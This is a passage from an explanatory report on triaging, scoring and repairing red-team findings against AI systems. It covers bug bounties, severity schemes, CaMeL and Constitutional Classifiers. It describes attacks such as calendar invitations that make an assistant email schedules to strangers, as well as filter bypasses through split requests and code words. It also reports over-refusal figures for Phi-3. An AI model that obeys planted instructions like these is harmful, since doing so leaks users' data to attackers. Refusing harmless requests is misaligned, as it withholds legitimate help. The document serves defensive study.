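Making ten times as many attempts narrows the interval to about a third of its width. For the accountancy firm, 20 attempts are probably enough, because it would want to fix the weakness whether the rate was 12% or 54%. A developer comparing two versions of a model would need more attempts.

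The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the tester chose the message before counting. If the tester wrote 50 messages, tried each 20 times and reported only the best result, 30% is probably too high, because the best of 50 results is likely to be partly luck. The tester can correct for this by running a new set of attempts with the chosen message. The interval still applies only to that message, not to how the assistant handles other hidden text.

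### Two hundred reports at DEF CON

Hackers and defenders argued over this kind of evidence at the DEF CON conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports and paid $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund.

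To win, a participant had to show that the model's documentation was wrong. The organisers had published a *model card*, a description of the model's purpose and performance, and had deliberately filled it with lofty claims. The judges considered whether a reported problem was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. Under this test, wrong answers count as a flaw only when they occur more often than the documentation states, and no attacker needs to be involved.

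The main dispute was over submissions based on a single prompt. In network security, one working demonstration is normally enough, so many participants sent in one prompt that had produced one harmful answer. The judges sent most of these back because a single failure might be bad luck. This frustrated one security engineer, and during the first day the judges changed the rules to offer $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, since they could mass-produce them and earn $50 for each. At the end of the day the judges stopped paying the small award for jailbreaks, which frustrated the engineer again. After several conversations with the judges, he put together broader evidence and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. In total he won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out.

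McGregor and colleagues conclude that a reporting programme should aim at systematic flaws but still give some limited reward for single examples. They think the engineer wouldn't have persisted without the early $50 payments.

According to its model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which a reader could take to include legal advice. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the judges rewrote the card to exclude that use. The model itself did not change, so it would still have answered legal questions. McGregor and colleagues expect the new wording to help responsible users, and point to two earlier incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up.

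The reports also led the judges to a fault in their own set-up. A separate program, WildGuard, screened requests to OLMo and was supposed to return a fixed refusal when it detected a harmful one. In the version at DEF CON, it instead instructed OLMo to refuse, which OLMo didn't always do. The participants couldn't see this setting, so their transcripts appeared to show a model failure when the cause was partly an integration mistake.

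The judges, who wrote this account, could talk to participants in person because everyone was in the same hall. Most companies lack that advantage, and the judges doubt that the event would have worked without it. They also had a log of every prompt and answer, which stopped participants from showing only the failures. For an online version, they would want clearer instructions, a record of each reporter's past accuracy and a way for reporters to label the model's answers as safe or unsafe.

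### Is the report valid?

The DEF CON panel had 200 reports and few judges, so it made quick checks first and closely studied only the reports that passed. Most reports failed early, usually because the problem wasn't significant enough. The accountancy firm can do the same, first checking whether it can reproduce the finding.

If an attack works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 17% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.7⁵) and may close a valid report. After 20 tries, the chance is below 0.1%. But if the attack works only 10% of the time, 20 tries would still miss it 12% of the time. The engineer should therefore base the number of tries on the reported success rate. The engineer also needs to test the right version of the system, and Microsoft pays only for flaws that still work on the latest one.

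According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI's safety bounty covers text that hijacks an AI agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half of the time. The hidden message's measured rate of 30% would fall short, although an attack that truly works half the time would produce six or fewer successes in 20 attempts about 6% of the time. A minimum like this saves the triage team a lot of work, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a scammer who sent the message to 1,000 firms with the same assistant would mislead about 300 of them.

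The firm then checks for duplicates, which are harder to identify in AI systems than in ordinary software. If ten testers each hide a differently worded instruction in an email, the firm receives ten transcripts of what may be one weakness. Treating each as new rewards testers for rewording the same attack, but if the firm merges them all, it may overlook one email that got past the mail filter by a different route. Grouping reports by the safeguard that failed largely avoids both problems. Microsoft usually declines to pay for reports of a whole pattern of vulnerability once it is looking for a broad fix, so a correct and original report can still earn nothing.

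The firm must then decide whether the behaviour is a flaw or is what the designers intended. The wrong deadline is an easy case, but many others are harder. The DEF CON judges found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it or where the user lived, since certain pictures of religious figures, for example, are taboo in some countries. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes a similar problem at a 2023 trial at Howard University, where the organiser couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. One person could do the first sorting, but final grades needed more than one, and the trial needed about one grader for every five participants.

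McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer with nobody qualified to judge reports about a particular use, such as medicine, should consider prohibiting that use. They also contrast two ways of documenting what a model is for. A developer can permit everything and add exclusions as problems appear, which is roughly what happened with legal advice, or list the uses it supports and treat the rest as unsupported. Listing supported uses makes triage much easier, but it is unattractive to companies that sell their models as good for almost anything. McGregor and colleagues think the best answer is probably a combination.

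### Rating severity

Security teams usually rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives it a score from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the system over the internet, whether the attack needs an account or some action by a user, and how badly the attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

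CVSS has no entry for a measured success rate, hate speech or bad medical advice. It also takes little account of what an AI agent might do with a flaw. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives the example of a database flaw that is much less serious in a passive reporting tool than in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but that safety findings need an assessment specific to the customer.

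Microsoft extended its severity ratings to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). In the scheme that followed, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its consequences. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately, under its principles for responsible AI. The scheme is quick to apply and gives engineers the information they most need about a data leak, but it gives no security rating to a false answer, however much harm the answer causes.

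OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Spektion, a security vendor, still listed it as version 0.8 in mid-2026. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including how freely it acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, how much it remembers and how hard its decisions are to trace. If *F* is the total, the score is

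AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if the defences around the agent are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. Scores of 9 or more are Critical, 7 to 8.9 High, 4 to 6.9 Medium, and anything lower is Low.

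In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). The agent's factors add up to 6.5, and the final score is 7.1 (High). OWASP concludes that when most of the score comes from the agent's powers, blue team engineers should reduce those powers, since patching the original flaw will hardly change the risk.

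AIVSS produces some odd results. Of OWASP's ten example flaws, all without effective mitigation, CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. Some bunching is natural because OWASP picked examples of serious risks, but it also tells users to ignore differences within a band, so a team with seven Critical flaws gets little help in choosing where to start. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 gets only 6.7, or Medium, if the assessor considers the defences strong. OWASP says the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences is provisional and will be adjusted as organisations report their experience.

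Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, uses two scores for cases where a user asks a model for help with a crime, which none of these schemes is designed to handle. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), graders first score the request before seeing the answer, because a request looks more innocent after a harmless answer and more malicious after a dangerous one. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A working program brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user then only has to find a target.

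The two scores together give a priority from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). Suppose a model writes a working tool that scans software for weaknesses. The finding is medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim. Graders disregard cover stories and judge the whole conversation, since an attacker can ask for a dangerous program in harmless-looking pieces. A model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request, which matters in this field because most people who ask for such help are defenders.

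A violation rate alone does not show these distinctions. In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The worst, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), produced a violation on 44% of them, while the two best stayed below 1%. Those figures show which models are more permissive, but a developer would also need the priorities to know whether its model's violations were mostly P0 or P2.

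### One wrong deadline, two ratings

Microsoft's scheme and OWASP's treat the firm's finding very differently. The attacker has changed what the assistant writes but hasn't obtained any data or used anybody's privileges. Microsoft classes that as a content-related issue with no security severity.

Under OWASP's scheme, the assessor first calculates a CVSS score. It is 5.3 here, because a stranger can attack over the internet without an account, the employee only does something routine, and the result is a limited loss of integrity. The assessor then scores the assistant on ten factors. It scores 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and varying its answers. It scores 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its patchy logs and its short memory, and 0 for the other three factors, so the total, *F*, is 5. With a working demonstration and no effective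 defence, the final score is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 7.6, which is High.

So one team would pass the finding to the people who deal with inaccurate or offensive content, and another would put it near the top of the security list. The second choice seems better for an accountancy firm, since clients pay it to get deadlines right. Microsoft has good reason to keep reports of wrong answers out of its security queue, because it has to sort reports about every kind of wrong answer from a general assistant. If the hidden text had made the assistant send the client's tax return to the stranger, the two teams would mostly agree, because Microsoft would rate that Important or Critical.

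The OWASP score is also less precise than it looks, because it falls to 6.3, or Medium, if the assessor counts the mail filter as a partial defence. Neither scheme uses the success rate, so the score would be the same if the attack had worked in all 20 attempts instead of six. A team that wants to report both has to put the success rate, with its interval, next to the rating.

### Owner, deadline and reply

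Whoever can change the safeguard that failed should own the finding. For the wrong deadline, that could be the person who runs the firm's mail filter, the vendor that built the assistant or the developer that trained the model. The firm has to send its own report to the vendor and the developer.

Even within one company, it may not be obvious where to send a report. OpenAI runs a safety bounty alongside its older security bounty, and staff from both sort the reports and may move them between the two. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even when they found them in a Microsoft product, but someone who can see only a chat window can't easily tell whether the flaw is in the model. The WildGuard fault at DEF CON lay in the connection between the two models, and a fault like that can easily end up with nobody responsible for it.

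The deadline for dealing with a flaw depends on how severe it is, whether attackers already know of it, and what kind of repair is possible. Some weaknesses are ones that nobody can promise to remove from a model completely, so it is better to set a date for a particular measure that someone can finish, such as stripping hidden text from incoming mail, than for a broad goal such as making the assistant resist prompt injection. The industry has no settled timetable. McGregor and colleagues regard it as an open question what a developer should disclose, when, and which flaws it is responsible for mitigating.

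The last step is to tell the reporter what the team decided and why. The DEF CON judges wrote standard replies for common reasons for rejection and individual replies for reports that got further in the review. Several participants used this feedback to turn a weak report into a good one. The team should also tell the reporter when they may publish. At the 2023 DEF CON event, the organisers and the AI companies agreed to wait six months before publication.

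### What bug bounties pay for

A company's bug bounty rules show which findings it most wants to hear about. The table compares what four developers accept. The entries for Anthropic and Google come from Longpre and colleagues and describe those companies' reporting channels in less detail.

| Company | Accepts | Excludes or sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Text that hijacks a user's agent; harmful actions by OpenAI's agents; exposure of its proprietary information; risks to accounts and the platform | General jailbreaks and breaches of content policy with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
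| Anthropic, form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own systems | Other companies' systems; reports that aren't about a vulnerability |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | Content violations, which have separate channels; illegal content, which goes to a legal reporting page |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security flaws rated Critical, Important or Moderate | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker; leaks of the assistant's standing instructions; harmful or false content |

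The companies mostly pay for attacks that hurt somebody other than the attacker and don't pay for getting a model to say something it shouldn't. OpenAI's program targets design or implementation problems that cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* gives rude language as an example of what the program excludes. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. It also occasionally runs private bounties on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

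These limits make practical sense because people can produce jailbreaks faster than anyone can assess them, as the DEF CON judges discovered, and engineers often learn nothing new from one more example. But the limits also leave some serious findings unpaid. The wrong tax deadline would probably earn nothing from Microsoft, which would class it as content, or from OpenAI, because the error appears less than half the time. Longpre and colleagues found that many jailbreaks are shared on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They blame confusing reporting channels, and a tester who expects no payment has even less reason to use them.

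Microsoft also pays more for better reports. Its Copilot bounty offers $8,000 for a high-quality report of a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, and $2,000 for a low-quality one. This is sensible because a good report saves engineers time on triage. Microsoft's 2026 event excluded any flaw that the company could address by changing only the documentation. The purpose of the DEF CON exercise was to change documentation, so a report like the one on legal advice would have earned nothing at Microsoft's event.

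### Flaws that affect several companies

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher normally tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. This gets complicated when the same attack works on models from five companies, because the researcher has to find each company's reporting channel, fill in its form and follow its rules. If the researcher tells only one company, the other four may never find out, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

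They propose a common form, FLARE-AI, which they developed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's competitor Meta. It accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not an attacker is involved. Three questions come first:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual material depicting children?

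If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the program stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions follow. The reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The program then writes the report in a format that other software can read, and the reporter can keep it or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI stores no central copy by default, which avoids creating a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal.

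Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of the form on real flaws, then fixed what confused them. They haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. It could also make triage harder, because if sending a report to ten organisations is as easy as sending it to one, ten teams may spend a morning on a flaw that concerns only one of them. The form has few compulsory fields, so a hurried reporter can still leave out the number of attempts.

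### When a program writes the reports

Automated testing can produce far more reports than people submit through forms. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* covers an AI agent from the security firm Dreadnode. An operator described goals in plain language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and scored the results. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model across 68 goals, with a reported success rate of 85%.

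The result is better evidence of how many attacks the agent can run than of how skilled it is. Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, and Dreadnode hasn't formally compared the agent with expert testers. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the paper's authors, says skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning and new kinds of attacks. Kimi 2.5 served as both attacker and judge because models with stricter safeguards sometimes refused to take part. Some of the apparent successes may therefore be errors by the judge.

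Dreadnode published some of the model's dangerous answers word for word, and Dheekonda confirmed that he hadn't coordinated with Meta beforehand. He described the work as a way to raise awareness and said the techniques were already public. That is a reasonable defence of describing the techniques, but a weaker defence of printing the answers. Advance notice might have achieved less than usual, since Meta can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded. It could still have given Meta time to warn the companies that build products on the model.

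The hard part for a blue team is checking the agent's findings. If the 85% applies to each attack, about 570 attacks appeared to succeed. At ten minutes each, checking an afternoon's output would take one person 95 hours, or more than two working weeks. Help Net Security expects the valuable skill in this work to shift from running attacks to deciding which of several hundred findings are real risks in a particular product.

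The team can estimate how many of the 570 findings are genuine by checking a random sample. If 40 out of 50 are genuine, the exact 95% interval is about 66% to 90%, so between 380 and 510 of all the findings are probably genuine. The team can then sort the findings by technique. In Dreadnode's test, attacks that gave the model a persona reached 100%, while those that disguised the request in an encoding reached 75%, so a team could reasonably start with the personas. Sampling won't find the one result in 570 that would be a disaster in a particular product, so somebody who knows the product still has to look through the worst categories individually.

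## How a finding becomes a fix

Suppose a veterinary practice uses an AI assistant that can read calendar invitations, edit the calendar and send email. A red team sends the practice an invitation from an unknown address, with a line in the description telling the assistant to email the week's appointments to a stranger. When a receptionist asks what's on today, the assistant answers her and also sends the email. The attack works in 12 of 40 attempts. After triage confirms the finding, somebody has to decide what to change.

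Similar attacks have worked on real products. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used an invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant delete a user's calendar events and open the windows of an apartment. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes another variant, which could expose private meeting data. A mitigation for that variant now exists.

### From one invitation to its cause

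A single successful prompt, Bullwinkel and colleagues write, gives testers little insight into which other prompts would cause the same failure. Root-cause analysis, the search for the weakness behind a successful attack, therefore depends largely on experiments. The assistant's vendor can change one thing at a time and repeat the attack:

- *Reword or translate the line.* If the attack still works, the wording isn't the cause.
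- *Put the line in an email.* If it works there too, the cause isn't in the calendar software.
- *Send it from a colleague's address.* If that makes no difference, the assistant takes no account of who wrote the text.
- *Ask for a different action.* If the assistant will also delete appointments, the leaked schedule is only one possible result of the weakness.

If the attack works every time, the weakness is that the assistant reads other people's text while holding all the powers it needs to serve the receptionist. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says that models have difficulty telling instructions from data because products join a user's trusted request and untrusted text into one stream. If the vendor blocks only the tested sentence, an attacker can write a different one.

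Sometimes the experiments show that the suspected component is not at fault. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Anthropic's filters in which one report seemed to show a jailbreak that worked on every question. The filter had flagged the harmful answers, but a bug in the surrounding software then let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words), so retraining the filter would not have fixed the problem.

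### What each repair can do

The vendor can fix a problem at several layers. The times below are rough estimates for a team that controls the layer it needs to change. A team that has to ask another company for the change will wait longer.

| Repair | Time to deploy | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch ordinary code | Hours to weeks | Every attack that needs that flaw | Usually none |
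| Remove a permission | Minutes to weeks | Every attack that needs the permission | They lose a function |
| Require confirmation | Days to weeks | Every attack that needs the action, if people read before approving | Interruptions |
| Separate instructions from data | Months | Attacks that add or change actions | Some tasks fail, and each costs more |
| Block a known wording | Minutes to hours | One attack and close copies | A few wrong refusals |
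| Retrain a filter | Days to weeks | A family of similar attacks | Some wrong refusals; slower or dearer service |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Hard to predict | Occasional odd refusals |
| Close an account | Minutes | One attacker, until that person opens another | Innocent people sometimes lose access |
| Accept the risk | Immediately | Nothing | They stay exposed |

The practice's calendar software adds every invitation automatically. A programmer can change it to hold invitations from strangers until someone accepts them, so the assistant won't read them before then. The change gives the receptionist a little more work when new clients book, and it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a colleague's account. For some flaws, ordinary engineering is the only remedy. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed encrypted chatbot answers from the lengths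 of their tokens. It exploited no weakness in the model, and only sending the data more securely could mitigate it.

As with the library's assistant, removing the permission to email outsiders would stop this leak. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) generalises this into a rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the paper's simplest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text planted in those results can't influence it. But it also couldn't summarise the day's appointments, which is most of what the receptionist wants.

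Requiring confirmation keeps the function but makes a person approve each use. Google, for example, may have Gemini ask the user before it deletes a calendar event. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, so a receptionist who confirms 60 emails a day may well confirm the stranger's too. The vendor could have the assistant ask only when it writes to an address for the first time, which would interrupt her far less often.

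The system prompt is the product's standing instructions to the model. Adding a sentence that tells the assistant to ignore commands in invitations takes minutes and may lower the attack's success rate. But the model still has to tell a command from an appointment, which it failed to do before. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class such prompt changes as heuristics that offer no guarantee.

Closing an account works best against someone who needs to keep using the product, such as a customer trying one jailbreak after another. The stranger in this case has no account with the assistant's vendor. The practice can block the stranger's address, but the stranger can get another for free.

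### Separating instructions from data

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to contain prompt injection even when the model itself remains vulnerable. Suppose the receptionist writes: "Email today's schedule to the visiting vet. Her address is in the meeting notes." Going by Willison's account, the system would work as follows:

1. A *privileged model* receives the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that reads the notes, finds the address, reads the calendar and sends the email.
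2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. This model must return a value of a set type, here an email address, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the value inherits the labels, so an address taken from untrusted notes stays untrusted.
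5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It might send email to known addresses freely and ask the receptionist about any other.

Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. The last two steps deal with a flaw that DeepMind's researchers found in it. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the program but can trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. Without labels, the program would then send the schedule to the attacker.

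CaMeL would stop the red team's attack. When the receptionist asks what's on today, the program contains no step for sending email, and nothing in an invitation can add one. But it wouldn't stop every attack through the calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if an assistant follows a fixed plan to email the day's schedule to the user's boss, planted text could still alter the body of the email. Similarly, an invitation might make the receptionist's assistant leave a surgery out of its summary.

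The protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes and increase the tokens it uses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let four attacks through. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. Both papers propose a competing defence, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL, so other teams might get better results. Some of the loss also depends on whether engineers have documented each tool's output format in advance, which the privileged model needs because it writes its program before it sees what any tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes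 this documentation as a modest, one-time job.

The policies in step 5 provide much of the security and seem to cause much of the drop in completed tasks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Separating instructions from data doesn't help much when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in the data. Two other attacks succeeded without policies because the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so the file's author was in control.

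Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner isn't allowed to see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could also display a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch that was already in the plan.

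### A filter today and a permission next month

The vendor can block the tested line in an afternoon, but redesigning the assistant takes longer. Suppose a new rule catches 95% of exact or near copies and half of reworded versions. The attack worked 30% of the time, so the success rate falls to 1.5% for copies and 15% for reworded versions. The rule is worth adding at once because anyone can copy an attack on the day it becomes public.

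Removing the permission takes six weeks, because the vendor must first find out which practices use the assistant to email laboratories and pet owners. The vendor then restricts outgoing email to addresses that each practice has approved. The success rate for sending a schedule to an unknown address is then zero, however the attack is worded.

The vendor still has a reason to keep the filter, because the new permission does not stop an invitation that hides a surgery from the summary, an attack that sends no email. The filter makes both kinds of attack succeed less often, and the permission limits the damage from those that get past it. A team in a hurry might close the ticket on the first day because the red team's sentence no longer works, but the assistant could still send the schedule to anybody who phrased the request differently.

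### Repair from a single example

When a new jailbreak appears, defenders often have only a few transcripts of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection could be built from so few examples. The researchers proposed watching for new attacks and repairing the system quickly, instead of trying to resist every attack in advance, because even some of the best defences of the time had failed publicly within hours of release.

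They took six known jailbreak strategies and gave each defence a few successful examples. A language model then imitated the examples, making 1,000 attempts per strategy at writing similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers call this step *proliferation*. They used the enlarged collection in five ways:

- to write text-matching rules
- to retrain the filter that screens requests
- to train a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts
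- to show the filter the known attacks most similar to each new request
- to write a protective passage that the system adds to the user's prompt

The researchers tested each repair on new attacks of the same kind and on variants the defence hadn't seen. For example, the defence might see requests in one cipher and then face requests in Morse code. After the defence had seen one example of each strategy, retraining the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar kind and 93.6% on the variants, averaged over three models. The text-matching rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but, like a rule that blocks one sentence in an invitation, were much less effective against variants.

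Proliferation made retraining much more effective. The filter let through 12% of attacks across both tests when retrained without generated attacks, and about 1.3% when retrained with the full set. The protective passage did better than retraining without generated attacks, but hardly improved when the researchers added them. All five repairs made the system refuse more harmless requests, though retraining added very few refusals.

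The researchers supplied the variants in this test and designed none of them to get past the repaired filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it. Somebody also has to notice the first successful attack, and by then a user already has the harmful answer. Quick repair therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than misuse in which one answer can do serious harm.

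### Filters built before the attack

Three of the five researchers also worked on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained before an attack appears. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. One filter trained on these examples checks the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data.

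Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by prototype filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some extracted part of the information. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained an improved version. Compared with the model without filters, this version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, used 23.7% more computation, and raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked in automated tests from 14% to over 95%. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the prototype, although the paper's abstract mentions them close to the improved version's low refusal rate.

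### Break-fix cycles

In a break-fix cycle, a red team attacks, the defenders repair, and the red team attacks the repaired system. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft did this with its small Phi-3 language models. Engineers prepared safety examples, trained the model on them and used benchmarks to choose which versions an independent red team would test. The red team attacked those versions both as ordinary users asking directly for harmful content and as moderately skilled attackers using public jailbreaks. The engineers then turned the red team's findings into examples for the next round of training.

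After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. The same team's findings had guided the training, so the improvement may be smaller for attacks the team hadn't thought of. The models also refused many harmless requests. On one benchmark, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of inappropriate prompts and 26.4% of acceptable ones, while Meta's similar-sized Llama 3 refused 81.5% and 2.4%. When the red team tested a later model in the series, role-play over several turns still produced violent and sexual content in all four languages the team tried.

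In a more recent example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past the older design of Anthropic's filters. In one, attackers scattered the parts of a harmful request through harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble them. In the other, they had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. These tricks make the model less capable, but by varying amounts. One attack of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another reduced it to 49%, so attackers can probably find others that do less damage.

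Anthropic's researchers found that both attacks worked because one filter read only the request and the other read only the answer, and either text could look innocent on its own. They replaced the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. If they had instead trained the filters to recognise talk of food flavorings, attackers would have chosen another code.

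Retesting showed fewer successful attacks, but the new filter took 50% more compute to run, so the next rounds aimed to reduce that. In the final version, every exchange is checked by a linear probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. The system sends the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a larger filter and combines the two scores. The probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

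The table shows the results for each version. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if exploiting it makes the model answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost of the filters (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
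| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found four attacks on the older design that got all eight questions answered, and one such attack on the exchange classifier. They found none on the final version in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none on the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

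The savings in computing are much clearer than the gain in security from the last step. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The filters also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had reached 0.073%.

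A strong filter also gives a company more time to notice repeated failed attacks and close the attacker's account. Testers took 30 hours to find the one high-risk attack on the final version, or about 3,400 attempts at their average rate.

### Accepting what is left

Some risk will remain after these repairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues think defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. At some point the next repair costs more than it is worth, and someone has to decide to accept the weakness.

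The person who accepts the risk of an unfixed flaw should be named in writing and have the authority to pay for a repair or switch the function off. An engineer without that authority is the wrong choice, even one who understands the flaw best. The record should describe what can still go wrong, why the owner accepts it, when the decision expires and what would reopen it sooner.

At the veterinary practice, an invitation can still make the assistant leave a surgery out of its summary. The practice manager might accept this risk for six months, because the vets check the calendar before they operate. If the vendor later lets the assistant phone pet owners about their appointments, the manager should reconsider at once, because owners can't check the calendar if the assistant gives them a wrong time.

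## Training models on the attacks that red teams find

A developer can also retrain the model itself on attacks so that it learns to resist them, which engineers call *adversarial training*. The veterinary practice's red team produced only one malicious invitation, far too few to train on. To get thousands of examples, developers train a second language model to write attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes combining automated attacks with training as common practice in industry, and calls it purple teaming.

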